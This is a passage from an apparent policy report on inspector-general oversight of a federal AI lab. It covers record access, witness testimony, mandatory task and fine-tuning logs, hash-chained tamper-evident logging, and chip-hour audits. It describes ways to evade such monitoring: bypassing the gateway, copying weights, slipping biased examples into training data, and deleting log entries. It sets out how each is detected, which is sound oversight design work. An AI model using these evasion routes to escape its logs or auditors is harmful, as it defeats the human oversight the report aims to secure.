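Negotiation should come first, since an initial refusal may come from an administrator with a real security concern, but it can go on for too long. The earliest request with an exact date on Cuffari's list of refusals was from January 10, 2025, and he wrote to Noem about the denials on December 19, more than 11 months later. Records can disappear in the meantime. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) told Congress that the Secret Service had erased many text messages from January 5 and 6, 2021 while replacing devices, after the OIG had asked for the agency's electronic communications. An AI lab might delete logs automatically every few weeks, so the IG's first request should include a written demand to preserve them.

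The next step is to report the refusal to the agency's head, which starts the 30 days before notice to Congress is due. Cuffari's letter to Noem was such a report, and Percival replied 42 days later. If an IG at an AI lab asked for records on September 1 of an election year, negotiated for six weeks as Education's OIG did, and only then reported the refusal, the notice to Congress would not be due until November 12, after the election. The IG would do better to report the refusal within days and keep negotiating during the 30 days.

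An IG can also report a serious or flagrant problem to the agency's head, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. The Environmental Protection Agency's IG, who also oversees the Chemical Safety Board, used one of these "seven-day letters" in 2013 when the board withheld documents. The letter suits a refusal that blocks an urgent inquiry, but the head reads it first, so a head under suspicion gets up to a week's warning before Congress sees it.

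The IG can also go to Congress directly, as Cuffari did. The next day Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, raised Cuffari's letter with Noem at a hearing. According to Government Executive's *Homeland Security Department is stonewalling watchdog investigations, GOP senator alleges* (2026), Tillis said he would hold up legislative business until the department answered his questions. Such a threat from the president's own party probably puts more pressure on an agency than many letters from the opposition. Publicity has also changed the law before. Horowitz (2015), in *Inspector General Access to All Records Needed For Independent Oversight*, took his case to a Senate committee 16 days after the Justice Department's lawyers ruled against him, and Congress passed the Empowerment Act the next year.

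Pasternak reports in *Undoing Accountability*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that President Trump removed Rocque as Education's acting IG on June 4, 2025, 12 days after her letter. That November, Trump fired the Federal Housing Finance Agency's IG, Joe Allen, who was preparing to tell Congress that the agency was not cooperating. Other IGs have probably noticed the timing, though it does not prove a motive.

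Finally, Congress can attach conditions to the agency's money. This is slow because it usually has to wait for the annual spending bills, and the conditions can expire with the funding. Cuffari sent his March letter under a reporting duty in a spending law that he said was technically no longer in effect. Withholding a whole department's money can also hurt the IG. Fox News reported that the 2026 funding lapse at DHS had forced the OIG to pause most of its audits and inspections, and Cuffari wrote that talks over further refusals would resume only when the lapse ended. For an AI lab, Congress could instead withhold part of the budget for new chips until the IG certified that the logins worked.

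### Could the inspector general sue?

As the law stands, an IG probably could not sue its own agency for access to its systems. The IG Act does not mention such suits, and federal law generally reserves the government's litigation for the Justice Department, so the IG would need the Attorney General's lawyers to bring a case against another part of the executive branch. No IG appears to have won an order for records against its own agency.

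Even with a lawyer, the IG would have to persuade a judge that the case was a real dispute between opposed parties, as federal courts require, because an IG and an agency head both answer to the president. The IG's best precedent is United States v. Nixon (1974), in which the Supreme Court let the Watergate special prosecutor enforce a subpoena for the president's tapes although both men belonged to the executive branch. The Court relied on a regulation that gave the prosecutor explicit power to contest claims of privilege and protected him from dismissal. IGs have no comparable power to litigate, and a president can remove them. The same doubt would arise even if the lab's governing statute gave the IG a right to sue.

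An IG who suspected a crime could also ask a prosecutor to obtain a grand jury subpoena for the lab's records. Cuffari cited a 1997 appeals court ruling that an agency has no privilege of its own against federal criminal investigators. In that case, the White House had tried to withhold its lawyers' notes from a grand jury working with Kenneth Starr, an independent counsel, and the court ordered it to hand them over. But the law that created independent counsels expired in 1999, so an IG would now have to rely on an ordinary federal prosecutor, who works for the Attorney General. Much partisan use might also break only civil service rules, leaving a grand jury with nothing to investigate.

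### What access to ask for at an AI lab

The IG should ask for these logins when the lab opens, before there is anyone to investigate.

| Records | Read-only access needed | What an extract might omit |
|---|---|---|
| Task records | Every tasking on every network, including those started by agents and scheduled jobs | An agent's nightly searches on a candidate |
| Training records | Fine-tuning jobs, the data used in them, and all past versions of system prompts | A fine-tuning job labelled as a test, or a system prompt used for only three days |
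| Access lists | Current and past lists of who may use each model, change its instructions, copy its weights or enter each compartment | The account of an appointee who has since left |

The law should forbid the lab to revoke an OIG login without giving the IG and Congress 30 days' written notice. The OIG lost its login at ICE after ten years of uninterrupted access. The lab could still suspend a hacked account without notice, provided it gave the OIG a replacement within a day or so.

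When the OIG searches through a login rather than an extract, the lab's administrators can usually see what it searches for, so a search for the director's taskings could alert the director. The lab could avoid this by sending a full copy of its task records every night to a secure room that the OIG controls, where the OIG's staff could search them unobserved. The lab's security officers would have good reason to dislike this, because it would create a second store of very sensitive material to guard. But the copy seems worth the risk at a lab whose leadership might be the subject of an investigation.

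If the lab insisted on scoping memos, the IG could accept them for audits, as long as a memo could cover a whole class of records, such as every tasking by any user in a given year. The IG should not need a scoping memo for a criminal investigation.

The statute needs to guarantee access to compartmented programs, because the refusals at DHS came at the last administrative step, after everyone with authority over the programs had agreed. The law could admit the IG and a fixed number of cleared staff, perhaps six, to each of the lab's programs on the day the program opens. If the lab had not briefed them within five working days, any official already in the program could do it. For programs that belong to other agencies, the lab would have to brief them as soon as the owner approved. The IG would also need a complete register of the compartments, including those the lab's staff are not allowed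 to discuss, to know which ones to ask about.

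## Obtaining testimony from staff, contractors and the White House

Full access to a lab's systems would show an IG what people did with its models, but often not why. If an official gives an order aloud, the task record may name only the person who typed it in, and the IG has to ask that person where the order came from. The IG's power to make a witness answer depends mostly on who employs them.

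### The lab's own employees

Federal employees generally have a duty to answer an investigator's questions about their work, and an agency can dismiss someone who refuses. The Fifth Amendment complicates this because nobody has to give evidence against themselves in a criminal case. In Garrity v. New Jersey (1967), police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets had answered questions under threat of losing their jobs, and the Supreme Court did not let prosecutors use the answers against them. FLETC, which trains federal law enforcement officers, teaches IG investigators that such a threat works like a grant of "use immunity", which bars prosecutors from using the statement, or any evidence it led them to, against the employee who made it.

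Investigators therefore choose between two standard warnings. A Garrity warning keeps the interview voluntary. Investigators using the U.S. Coast Guard version tell employees that they need not answer, that they will not be disciplined solely for refusing, and that anything they say may be used as evidence in a criminal or disciplinary case. A Kalkines warning makes the interview compulsory, and an employee who refuses to answer can be fired. According to *OIG Warnings*, a guide from the postal supervisors' association NAPS, the answers can be used in civil and administrative proceedings but not in criminal ones. Prosecutors can still charge an employee for lying in the interview.

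An OIG should copy the relevant records before it compels anyone to talk. Suppose it compels a lab technician to talk in March, and he mentions a fine-tuning job from the previous autumn. If the OIG had already copied the job's records in February, prosecutors could still use them against him, because the records would have a source independent of his statement. Training slides from the Indiana OIG (2022) make the same point about state employees. If investigators found the records only because he mentioned them, he would have a good argument for keeping them out of court. His immunity would not protect whoever ordered the job, so the OIG should normally compel junior staff rather than the official it suspects.

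Investigators give a Kalkines warning when the government has decided not to prosecute the employee, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2005). Federal prosecutors make that decision, so the Attorney General's staff would have some control over the IG's interviews at an AI lab. If a prosecutor took six months to decide, the IG could conduct only voluntary interviews until then. A quick decision not to prosecute would let the IG compel answers at once, although those answers might make it harder for a later administration to bring charges.

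The warning also works only if a manager is willing to carry out the threat, because an IG cannot dismiss anyone. If the lab director's deputy refused to answer, the director would probably decide whether to punish the refusal. If the director refused, the decision would be up to the president, or to a department's Secretary if the lab sat inside a department.

### People who resign before the interview

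An employee can escape a Kalkines interview by resigning, because the agency can then no longer fire them. Most IGs can subpoena a former employee's documents but not their testimony. In March 2022 the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA OIG) reported that a former executive had violated ethics rules and her duty to cooperate with its investigation. The office had already told Congress of cases in which the power to compel testimony would have made a significant difference (VA OIG 2020). In June 2022 Congress gave the office the power to subpoena testimony.

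Under the U.S. Code's *Inspector General* section for Veterans Affairs, the IG must personally approve each subpoena for testimony and, where practicable, first offer the witness a chance to testify voluntarily. The IG must also notify the Attorney General, who has 10 days to block the subpoena if it would interfere with an ongoing investigation. The IG cannot subpoena testimony from a current federal employee, or from "any witness as part of any criminal proceeding". If a witness refuses, a federal district court can order them to comply.

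VA OIG (2023) described its first ten months with the power in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley. It had proposed four subpoenas, all for former employees, and the Justice Department had objected to none. One witness agreed to talk after learning that a subpoena was coming, and two testified after receiving one. The fourth, a former VA physician, accepted the subpoena and then refused to testify. A federal prosecutor took him to court in Montana in December 2022, and the judge had not ruled by April 12, 2023, the date of the letter. A similar delay in an investigation of an AI lab could easily run past an election.

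Grassley had also asked about the former executive. The IG thought a second interview might have produced more information, but declined to reopen the case because her conduct was more than two years old and the office's job was to improve current programs. That approach is sensible for a watchdog that oversees hospitals and benefits, but in a case of partisan use, a departed appointee's conduct may be all there is to investigate.

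The office now uses the power rarely, if at all. It served no testimonial subpoenas between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the VA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The power seems to have lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025, before Congress renewed it on November 12. A stopgap bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), which President Trump signed before the midterm elections, moved the next expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026.

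Few other IGs have a similar power to subpoena testimony. The Congressional Research Service's *Testimonial Subpoena Authority and Inspectors General* (2023) lists the Defense Department's IG, who must give the Attorney General seven days' notice, and the committee of IGs that oversees pandemic spending, which has no notice requirement. VA OIG (2021) adds the IG at Health and Human Services. It is harder to establish how often the Defense IG uses the power, because the duty to report its use to Congress applies to the Veterans Affairs IG. The Energy Department's IG does not appear to have the power, which weakens the case for putting an AI lab in that department.

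Congress has considered giving every IG the power to subpoena testimony. *The Push to Grow the Capacity of Inspectors General* (Gestiehr, 2023) describes a bill that Grassley, a Republican, and Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, introduced in the Senate in May 2021. The bill, which the Senate did not pass, would have covered contractors, grant recipients and former federal employees. The House passed a version with more controls, including notice to the Attorney General and approval of each subpoena by a panel of IGs. Congress then included other parts of the House bill in the defense authorization act for 2023 but left out the subpoena power. It does not appear to have extended the power to all IGs since.

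Supporters argue that an official should not be able to end an inquiry by leaving the government. Opponents fear that IGs would use the power without enough outside control, invade people's privacy, and avoid the protections that apply to a criminal search, such as probable cause. The Congressional Research Service says new procedures are harder to justify if IGs would seldom use them.

The record at Veterans Affairs answers some of this, since four proposed subpoenas in ten months do not look like abuse. The number served also understates the power's effect, because one witness talked as soon as the office mentioned a subpoena. But the office oversees a department of about 450,000 people, and a power it can leave unused for six months is not essential to most of its work. The case for the power would be stronger at an AI lab, where political appointees come and go quickly and their reasons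 for a tasking may never be logged. Gestiehr, who supports the power, also favours having a panel of IGs review subpoenas. At a lab whose misuse might involve people close to the president, a panel seems much safer than giving the Attorney General a veto.

### Contractor engineers

The Energy Department is the nearest comparison for a lab that relies on contractors' engineers, because companies and universities run 16 of its 17 national laboratories. A department order requires cooperation with its IG, and the laboratories' contracts extend that duty to the contractors, including for interviews.

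Other contracts may give the IG less access to contractor staff. The standard ethics clause in large federal contracts has long counted access to employees as part of a contractor's "full cooperation" with investigators, although employees need not waive their Fifth Amendment rights. But that part of the clause has not applied to purchases of commercial products and services. If the lab bought computing time or its first model as an ordinary commercial service, the supplier may never have promised to make its engineers available.

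Even a good clause binds the company rather than the engineer. If she refuses to talk, her employer decides whether to discipline her, and it may be reluctant to if it hopes for another contract from the lab's director. The IG could press the company to threaten her with dismissal, but a court might well see that as government coercion and give her answers the same immunity as a federal employee's compelled answers.

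Staff turnover makes testimony harder to obtain, and an AI lab's engineers could leave for a competitor at any time. In its 2021 testimony, VA OIG asked for power to compel testimony from former employees of current contractors and from employees of former contractors. It did not mention current employees of current contractors, presumably because the department could already reach them through the company. Before giving engineers accounts, an AI lab could require each of them to agree personally to answer the IG's questions during the job and for three years afterwards. The agreement would be hard to enforce against someone who had left, but a refusal could count against them the next time they needed a security clearance.

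### White House staff

Unlike a political appointee at the State Department, a presidential aide has no IG who can demand an interview, because the Executive Office of the President has no IG. The testimonial subpoena powers of the Veterans Affairs and Defense IGs would not help, since neither covers current federal employees. Congress presumably assumed that an employee's own agency could order them to talk. For a serving White House aide, that order would come from the president or the chief of staff.

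The best recent evidence of how the White House treats an auditor is GAO's *DOGE* (2026). It examined whether staff at the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting effort that President Trump created in January 2025, had completed ethics and record-keeping training and disclosed their finances. GAO identified 206 of these staff who held positions in the Executive Office of the President between January 20, 2025 and January 31, 2026. The Executive Office answered some questions and said that these staff received the same training as everyone else there, but it did not respond to requests for the training records, the financial disclosures or interviews.

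GAO also asked 25 agencies, since some of the same people held posts there. Nine agencies gave information on 64 people, of whom 49 had completed ethics training, 18 had completed records training and 38 had filed financial disclosures. Six agencies said they had nobody who fitted the description, and ten had not provided the information by July 23, 2026. One of the ten, Homeland Security, sent documents the next day in response to a January request. GAO wrote twice to Elon Musk, whom Trump had described as leading the effort. Someone signed for both letters, but GAO received no reply.

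These gaps show that an auditor can spend 17 months on a review and still be unable to answer a simple factual question. Some of the 64 may have completed their training at another agency, so the gaps do not show that anyone skipped it. The Office of Government Ethics, which supervises ethics programs across the executive branch, could not supply the missing information. Its officials told GAO that they had not reviewed an ethics program in the Executive Office since 2023.

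This administration has been hostile to GAO. According to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, has said that GAO should not exist. An IG might get more cooperation because it belongs to the executive branch. But GAO was asking for training certificates and disclosure forms, while an IG at an AI lab might ask more sensitive questions, such as who ordered a search for damaging material on a senator.

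The review suggests one way to get testimony from White House staff. GAO learned about individuals' training and disclosures largely from the agencies where they also had posts. If a White House aide also held a position at the lab, the lab's IG could demand an interview about the work done there. Staff turnover would still be a problem, since at least 128 of the 206 people had left the Executive Office by the end of January 2026.

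### An order by telephone

Suppose that on October 5 of an election year a presidential aide calls an engineer at the company that runs the lab's computing cluster. He asks her to have an AI agent collect everything in the government's files about a senator's family business and send it to a private email address. She does so that evening. In November the IG's staff find the task record, which names her and lists "phone call" as the authority for the task.

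| Person or record | What the IG can do | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer, if she still works for the company | Interview her under the contract's cooperation clause | The contract has no such clause, or she invokes the Fifth Amendment |
| The engineer, if she has left | Ask her; subpoena her testimony if the lab is in Defense | She declines, and a court takes months to rule |
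| The company's phone records | Subpoena them | They show the number and length of the call, but not the words |
| The lab's federal manager for the contract | Compel an interview with a Kalkines warning | The aide went around the manager, who knows nothing |
| The private email account | Subpoena the provider for the account holder's name | Reading the messages takes a warrant, and so a prosecutor |
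| The aide, while in office | Ask for a voluntary interview | He does not reply |
| The aide, after leaving office | Ask him; subpoena his testimony if the lab is in Defense | The White House claims that the conversation is privileged |

With some luck, the IG could prove that the call took place and that the engineer ran the job, and could identify the owner of the account that received the file. The only evidence of what the aide said would be the engineer's testimony, and she has an obvious reason to blame someone else. A note she made that evening, or a colleague she told at the time, would help a great deal. The IG probably could not find out whether the aide was acting for the president, for a campaign or for himself.

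The IG could do better if the lab's engineers accepted tasks only from a few named federal employees of the lab, who would have to record who requested each one. The aide would then need help from someone the IG could compel to talk, and an engineer who took his call directly would know she was breaking a rule. Congress could also require anyone outside the lab who gives it work, including White House staff, to agree to interviews with the lab's IG. A president might reject that condition on constitutional grounds. The lab could then refuse the work, although a director whom the president can dismiss would probably find that difficult.

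## Making sure that a record of each use of the models exists

The IG in the telephone case had a lead only because the lab had kept a task record with the engineer's name on it. Federal law does not guarantee such a record. Section 406 entitles an IG to the records and "other materials" available to the agency, but it does not require the agency to create any.

### What the records law requires

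The duty to create records comes mainly from the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to make and preserve "adequate and proper documentation" of their decisions, procedures and essential transactions. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, a memorandum sent to agencies on August 21, 2026, explains how the Act applies to AI. It starts from the position that using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records". Information becomes a federal record when an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and preserves it, or should preserve it, for its value as evidence or information.

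Under these tests, a prompt is likely to be a record if the agency saves it in its own system and somebody circulates it or uses it for an official purpose beyond personal convenience. An output is likely to be a record if the agency saves it and uses it for official business. The Archives gave the example of an employee who does early research on an AI platform for a white paper but neither uses nor circulates the results. The Act probably does not cover that material even if a log of the searches survives, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

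These tests work badly for partisan or personal use. Suppose an appointee asks a model about a senator's debts, reads the answer on the screen and repeats it to a campaign by telephone. The appointee has not circulated a document or made an official decision. The exchange looks like a "personal file", which the Archives treats as a non-record, and an agency can delete non-records without an approved schedule. A lawyer could argue that any search of government files is agency business and needs documenting, but the agency itself would decide. An improper use may therefore be less likely to leave a protected record than a proper one.

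Some AI products keep an audit trail, a log of a user's queries and results, which the user can switch on or off. If employees switch it on only to refresh their memory, and nobody else sees it or bases a decision on it, the Archives considers it likely to be a personal file. An agency may also choose to log everything its staff do on their work devices. Keeping that log does not make it a federal record, but using it in an investigation does. An IG could thus turn a log into a record by investigating, yet the lab might lawfully have deleted it the week before. (If the log still existed, section 406 would cover it, because "other materials" does not depend on the Archives' definition.)

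Material that only a vendor holds is even less secure. Under the Archives' reading, an agency has not necessarily "received" what a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively stores, unless someone downloads it or captures it in an agency system and uses it officially. EPIC's *Generative AI could raise questions for federal records laws* (2024) reports that Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the digital rights group, thought terms between Homeland Security and OpenAI left it unclear whether prompts and outputs were records. Zhou also asked whether an agency could search what the company stored.

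Forethought noted that government contracts often require zero data retention. Agencies have good reason to want this, since a company's servers are a poor place for sensitive government questions. But under such contracts the vendor stores nothing, so unless the agency keeps its own log, no record of the exchange survives.

A lab that built its own models would be better placed in one respect, because the Archives counts AI software that an agency creates, or pays a contractor to create, as a federal record. That probably protects the models. Copies of agency records used in training are federal records too. However, the memorandum covers five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarizing documents, drafting, transcribing meetings and revising text. It does not cover an agent that searches databases every night for weeks. The Archives has said it may issue more guidance as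 new uses emerge.

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that fail to create records of their AI interactions insulate their decisions from oversight. But the Archives was applying a definition that Congress wrote, and its memorandum does not stop agencies from keeping more. It also reminded agencies that their record policies must make possible "a proper scrutiny by the Congress or other duly authorized agencies". Some agencies had already set their own rules. The Army's chief information officer, for example, signed a memo meant to bring the service's AI products into line with records law (Edwards, 2025, *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA*).

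A separate law on presidential records covers White House staff, so a task assigned by an aide might leave one copy under each law. *Trump's AI chatbot conversations may have to be preserved as presidential records* (Dille, 2026) suggests that how far that law applies to AI is also unsettled.

Forethought proposes requiring comprehensive logging of government AI use and designating the logs as federal records. This would remove most of the doubt about whether prompts and audit trails count as records. But agencies might still not keep the logs for long, because they may destroy "transitory" records when they no longer need them and "intermediary" records once a later record exists. A lab could call every prompt an intermediary step towards the resulting document. Congress would therefore also have to set a retention period. Six years would be longer than both a presidential term and the five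 years that prosecutors have to bring charges for most federal crimes.

### What missing logs did to audits of DOGE

Auditors who arrive after the event depend on whatever records the agency kept, as GAO's audits of DOGE staff show. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (April 2026) examines two DOGE staff at the Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which handles payments for most federal agencies. One employee had an account that could view, copy and print data in three payment systems. For about a day, the account could also change data in one of them because of an administrator's mistake. GAO could check for changes because the account left logs, and it found none.

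The other employee had "over the shoulder" access, which meant asking bureau staff to open a payment system and show the data. This access left no log linked to the employee, and the bureau could not give GAO a full list of the systems involved. GAO tried to contact the employee and got no reply. At an AI lab, an appointee could likewise avoid being logged by asking an engineer to use a model and show the output.

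Even good logs need someone to review them. The employee with the account emailed two DOGE staff at another agency an unencrypted file with the names of more than 350 people and the payments made to them. The bureau reviewed daily reports of emails that carried personal information to outside organizations, but the reports left out emails to other federal agencies. It found the message only after the employee resigned, when it examined their laptop. Officials later judged the disclosure "low risk", but could not document whether the privacy officer had agreed, because that conversation took place by phone and the officer had since retired.

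GAO released a review of the National Labor Relations Board on the same day and under the same main title, *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026). A member of the board's IT staff had told Congress that DOGE members arrived in March 2025 and unlawfully entered the board's case systems. GAO examined only April 16 to July 25, 2025, to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the board's IG. Two people on loan to the board as its DOGE team had received accounts on two personnel systems, and GAO found no sign-ins by either of them in that period. But the board deleted the accounts in August, before GAO asked to see them, so GAO could not verify what access they had provided.

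Sources disagree about how much was lost. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026) reproduces part of a July article in Wired, which concluded that the digital records of what DOGE members had accessed, and when, were gone. GAO's footnotes describe a narrower loss. They refer to deleted accounts, and the board kept the main network accounts, whose logs GAO used to rule out sign-ins. On this evidence, the deletion destroyed records of what the accounts were permitted to do, but probably not records of whether they were used during those 14 weeks. The evidence doesn't cover March, the month that matters to the allegation. The IG's investigation was still open in July 2026.

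In September 2026 GAO reported on six more agencies. Four of them said their DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems, but GAO could not determine whether team members could view personal information or modify data. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about access. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that three agencies cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. The general counsel of a fourth, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, doubted that GAO could audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member.

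That last objection would not apply to an IG, who can start an audit without a request. But when an agency hands over nothing, an auditor still cannot tell whether it has no logs or is withholding them. The auditor also cannot count on the agency to fix problems quickly afterwards. GAO noted that by September the Treasury bureau had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations. A lab would need its logging in place on the day it opened, and someone outside the lab would need to hold some evidence of the logs.

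### What a task record should contain

The lab should route every request, from a person or an agent, through a single piece of software, usually called a gateway. The gateway writes the first part of the task record, passes the request to the model, and adds the rest as the work proceeds. If it cannot write to the record, it blocks the request. Users could not turn the gateway off.

The table lists what each record should hold, with invented entries for the engineer who took the presidential aide's call.

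| Field | What the lab stores | Entry in the telephone case |
|---|---|---|
| User | The verified person, including whoever started an agent or scheduled job, and anyone the user is acting for | The engineer, acting for a named White House aide |
| Authority | The project or written order, and the official who approved it | No project; "phone call" |
| Purpose | A short reason, written before the task runs | "Background on a family business" |
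| Model version | A fingerprint of the exact weights | The standard model, as updated on September 20 |
| System prompt | The full text in force at that moment | The standard text plus one added sentence about the senator |
| Data and tools | Every file, database and outside service the model reached | Loan and contract files; an email service |
| Output | The complete result, and where it went | A 40-page file, sent to a private address |
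| Later edits | Each change or deletion, who made it and when, and the earlier version | On November 2 the engineer's manager changed the purpose to "ethics check" |

Agencies are most likely to leave out the "acting for" part of the first field, which would have answered GAO's question about the employee looking over someone's shoulder. Both that part and the purpose field rely on the engineer's honesty, and a dishonest user can type "official business" as the purpose. A false entry still has some value, because it commits the user to an account before anyone asks questions, and investigators can compare it with the files the agent opened.

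Users would tire of writing a reason every time and would soon paste in the same one. The lab could instead assign each user to approved projects and ask for a new reason only when a task concerns a named person, a political party or an election. Some users would then avoid names in their prompts, so the gateway would also have to check which files the model opened.

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records automatically. That advantage exists only if the lab saves the reasoning with the output. An agent's reasoning might show that it understood the search was for a campaign. The reasoning may be incomplete, so the list of files and tools is firmer evidence.

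Lack of storage is a weaker excuse for not keeping records than it used to be. If the record of an average text task took up 50 kilobytes, 4 million tasks in a month would need about 200 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Long agent runs, video and training data would take far more.

### Records of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning needs a fuller record than a prompt does. For each run, the lab should keep:

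- the names of the people who requested, approved and carried out the run, and their stated purpose
- fingerprints of the weights before and after, and a copy of each version that anyone put to use
- every training example, including those that another model wrote, with its source
- the rule by which the run scored or rewarded the model's answers
- the code and settings, the number of chips and the hours they ran
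- the results of any tests, and a list of the systems that received the new model

The training examples are the most important item. If someone slipped 2,000 examples that favoured one official into a set of a million, an auditor with the set could search for that official's name, which would be much easier than working from the finished weights alone. The Archives' list of likely records includes copies of agency records used in training, but these 2,000 examples would probably be new text, which that phrase may not cover. The lab's statute should name training data explicitly. It should also cover failed and abandoned runs, because otherwise a technician could avoid the requirement by labelling a run a failure and keeping the weights.

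### How to expose a later deletion

A complete log is of little use if an administrator can remove part of it without being noticed. The usual defence relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from files. The widely used SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The lab could link its task records as follows.

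1. The gateway computes the hash of the first task record and stores it as link 1.
2. For the second record, it computes the record's hash, joins that to link 1, and hashes the two together to get link 2. It treats every later record in the same way, so link *n* = H(link *n*−1, H(record *n*)), where H is the hash function.
3. At the end of each hour, the gateway sends the latest link to the OIG, the National Archives and GAO, which store it with the time.
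4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the links from the lab's stored records and compares the results with the copies held outside.

If somebody deletes record 1,000, the later links no longer match the records. An administrator with full control of the system could recompute those links, and the chain would then look sound inside the lab but would not match the copies held outside it. To hide the deletion, the administrator would have to alter the copies at all three offices, including GAO, which works for Congress.

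In the earlier example, someone removes an agent's 248 searches on a Senate candidate, eight a night, from the October log. A random sample would probably miss the gap. With the chain, the auditor can test each hour separately by recomputing its link from the outside copy of the previous hour's link. If the eight nightly searches ran in different hours, 248 of October's 744 hourly checks would fail. If each night's eight ran within a single hour, 31 would fail. Either way, the auditor knows that someone tampered with the log and which hours they altered. The outside offices would have to store less than 50 kilobytes for the month.

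The links cannot restore the missing records, so the IG would need the OIG's own nightly copy of the log to recover them. The links also cannot reveal a record that was false from the start, or one that an administrator removed within the hour, before the link went out. Sending links every minute would leave less time for such removals and cost almost nothing.

The lab will sometimes have to delete text lawfully, for example when the text's retention period ends. The design allows for this because each link depends on a record's hash, not directly on its text. The lab can erase the text, keep the hash, and file the deletion order beside it.

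Changes to permissions belong in the same chain. If the labor board had recorded its access changes this way and kept the records, GAO could have seen what the two accounts were allowed to do even after the accounts were gone.

### Use that leaves no log

The chain protects only the records that the gateway wrote. An engineer with access to the cluster might bypass the gateway and run a copy of the model directly, perhaps describing the work as testing or repair. Someone might also copy the weights to machines elsewhere. In both cases the task log's chain would be unbroken, but the log would not include that use.

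Models run on chips, which are easier to count than prompts. An auditor can add up the chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) that the lab's machines could have supplied and compare the total with the chip-hours in the records of tasks and training runs. The count of chips should come from purchase records and a physical inspection, or from a contractor's bill, because a figure from the lab's own log could not be used to check that log.

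Suppose the lab has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 720-hour month, and the task and training records add up to 6.9 million. The difference of 300,000 chip-hours, or about 4 percent, equals about 417 chips running all month, which would be enough for a good deal of fine-tuning.

The gap could also be innocent. Chips sit idle while they await repair, between jobs, and while a large job waits for enough of them to come free. When engineers restart a training run that has crashed, the lost hours may not appear in its record. Some systems count the time a job reserved, while others count the time it used. A gap of 4 percent would not be surprising, and I would expect a gap of exactly zero to worry an experienced auditor more.

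The auditor then breaks down the gap. Repair tickets might account for 180,000 chip-hours, and the scheduling software might list another 90,000 as idle. That leaves 30,000 unexplained, the equivalent of about 42 chips running all month. The auditor can check the idle figure against electricity readings, since a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. If machines listed as idle were drawing full power on several nights, the IG would have specific machines and dates to ask about.

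This check works well for finding a hidden training run but is nearly useless for finding a hidden question. If each of the 248 searches on the candidate had used eight chips for 15 minutes, the month's total would be 496 chip-hours, less than 0.01 percent of the lab's capacity. No auditor would notice so small an amount among the hours lost to broken chips. For small uses, the lab has to make the gateway the only route to the model, by keeping the weights encrypted and releasing the key only to the gateway's machines. It should also log every attempt to copy the weights, because its chips and meters would not record any use of a copy outside the building.

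### Objections to keeping everything

Staff have reason to dislike a permanent record of every question they ask a model, since they may ask about an illness or how to report their boss. A director could also use the log to look for disloyal employees, which is the kind of misuse the IG is trying to detect. Federal employees usually have little privacy on government systems, but that does not remove the risk of a director misusing the log.

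Restricting who can read the log would help more than shortening it. Managers could see totals and costs, but anyone who wanted to read the text of someone else's tasks would need a written reason and the approval of two people, one of them outside the lab's leadership. The gateway would also log each reading. Employees should be able to get advice on reporting misconduct from the OIG without using the lab's models. Designating the logs as federal records would also open them to requests under the Freedom of Information Act, so Congress would have to say how the Act's exemptions for privacy and internal deliberation apply.

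Military and intelligence users would object that a written account of a secret operation can endanger the people in it. Few people should read such a record, so the lab can keep it on the same secret network as the operation, where cleared OIG staff with direct access could examine it. Only the hourly link would leave that network, and it doesn't reveal the content or number of tasks. Exempting these operations from logging would be much more dangerous, because anyone planning a partisan task would then have a reason to call it an operation.

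The hardest objection to answer is that the log store would hold the questions, files and plans of thousands of officials, and a foreign intelligence service might value it more than the models. The lab could keep a separate store for each network and encrypt them with keys that require both a lab officer and an OIG officer. It could also delete the text of routine tasks after a year and keep the other fields and the hash for the full six years. An IG who began an investigation in the third year would then know who had asked, when and with which files, but not what the model answered. The lab should therefore accept the risk of keeping the full record for six years for all fine-tuning and for tasks that concerned a named person, a party or an election.

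## Finding the people, money and tools for a technical audit

An OIG that received a nightly copy of a lab's task records would need engineers to maintain the copy, machine-learning staff to interpret the training records, and cleared investigators to follow up on the findings. Few OIGs are likely to have many such engineers, and the OIGs in the large departments have been shrinking.

### What the offices have now

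*Oversight diminished* (2026), an analysis of federal personnel data by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, found that the average Cabinet department's OIG had 19 percent fewer staff on May 31, 2026, than in December 2024. From October 2025 to March 2026, these offices issued 15 percent fewer audit reports and 25 percent fewer investigative reports than their average for 2020 to 2024. A separate count by Public Citizen, cited in Government Executive (2026), found that IG staff across the government had fallen by about 12 percent.

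The fall in reports probably exaggerates the lasting damage, because a 43-day government shutdown took up nearly a quarter of that half-year. But the shutdown does not explain the whole pattern. The OIGs at the Treasury, Education and Housing departments lost the most staff (31, 28 and 25 percent) and also had the steepest falls in investigative reports, all of more than 50 percent. The Partnership argues that IGs cut investigations first when they lose staff because they mostly choose which ones to open. An inquiry into partisan use of an AI lab would also be optional unless Congress required it.

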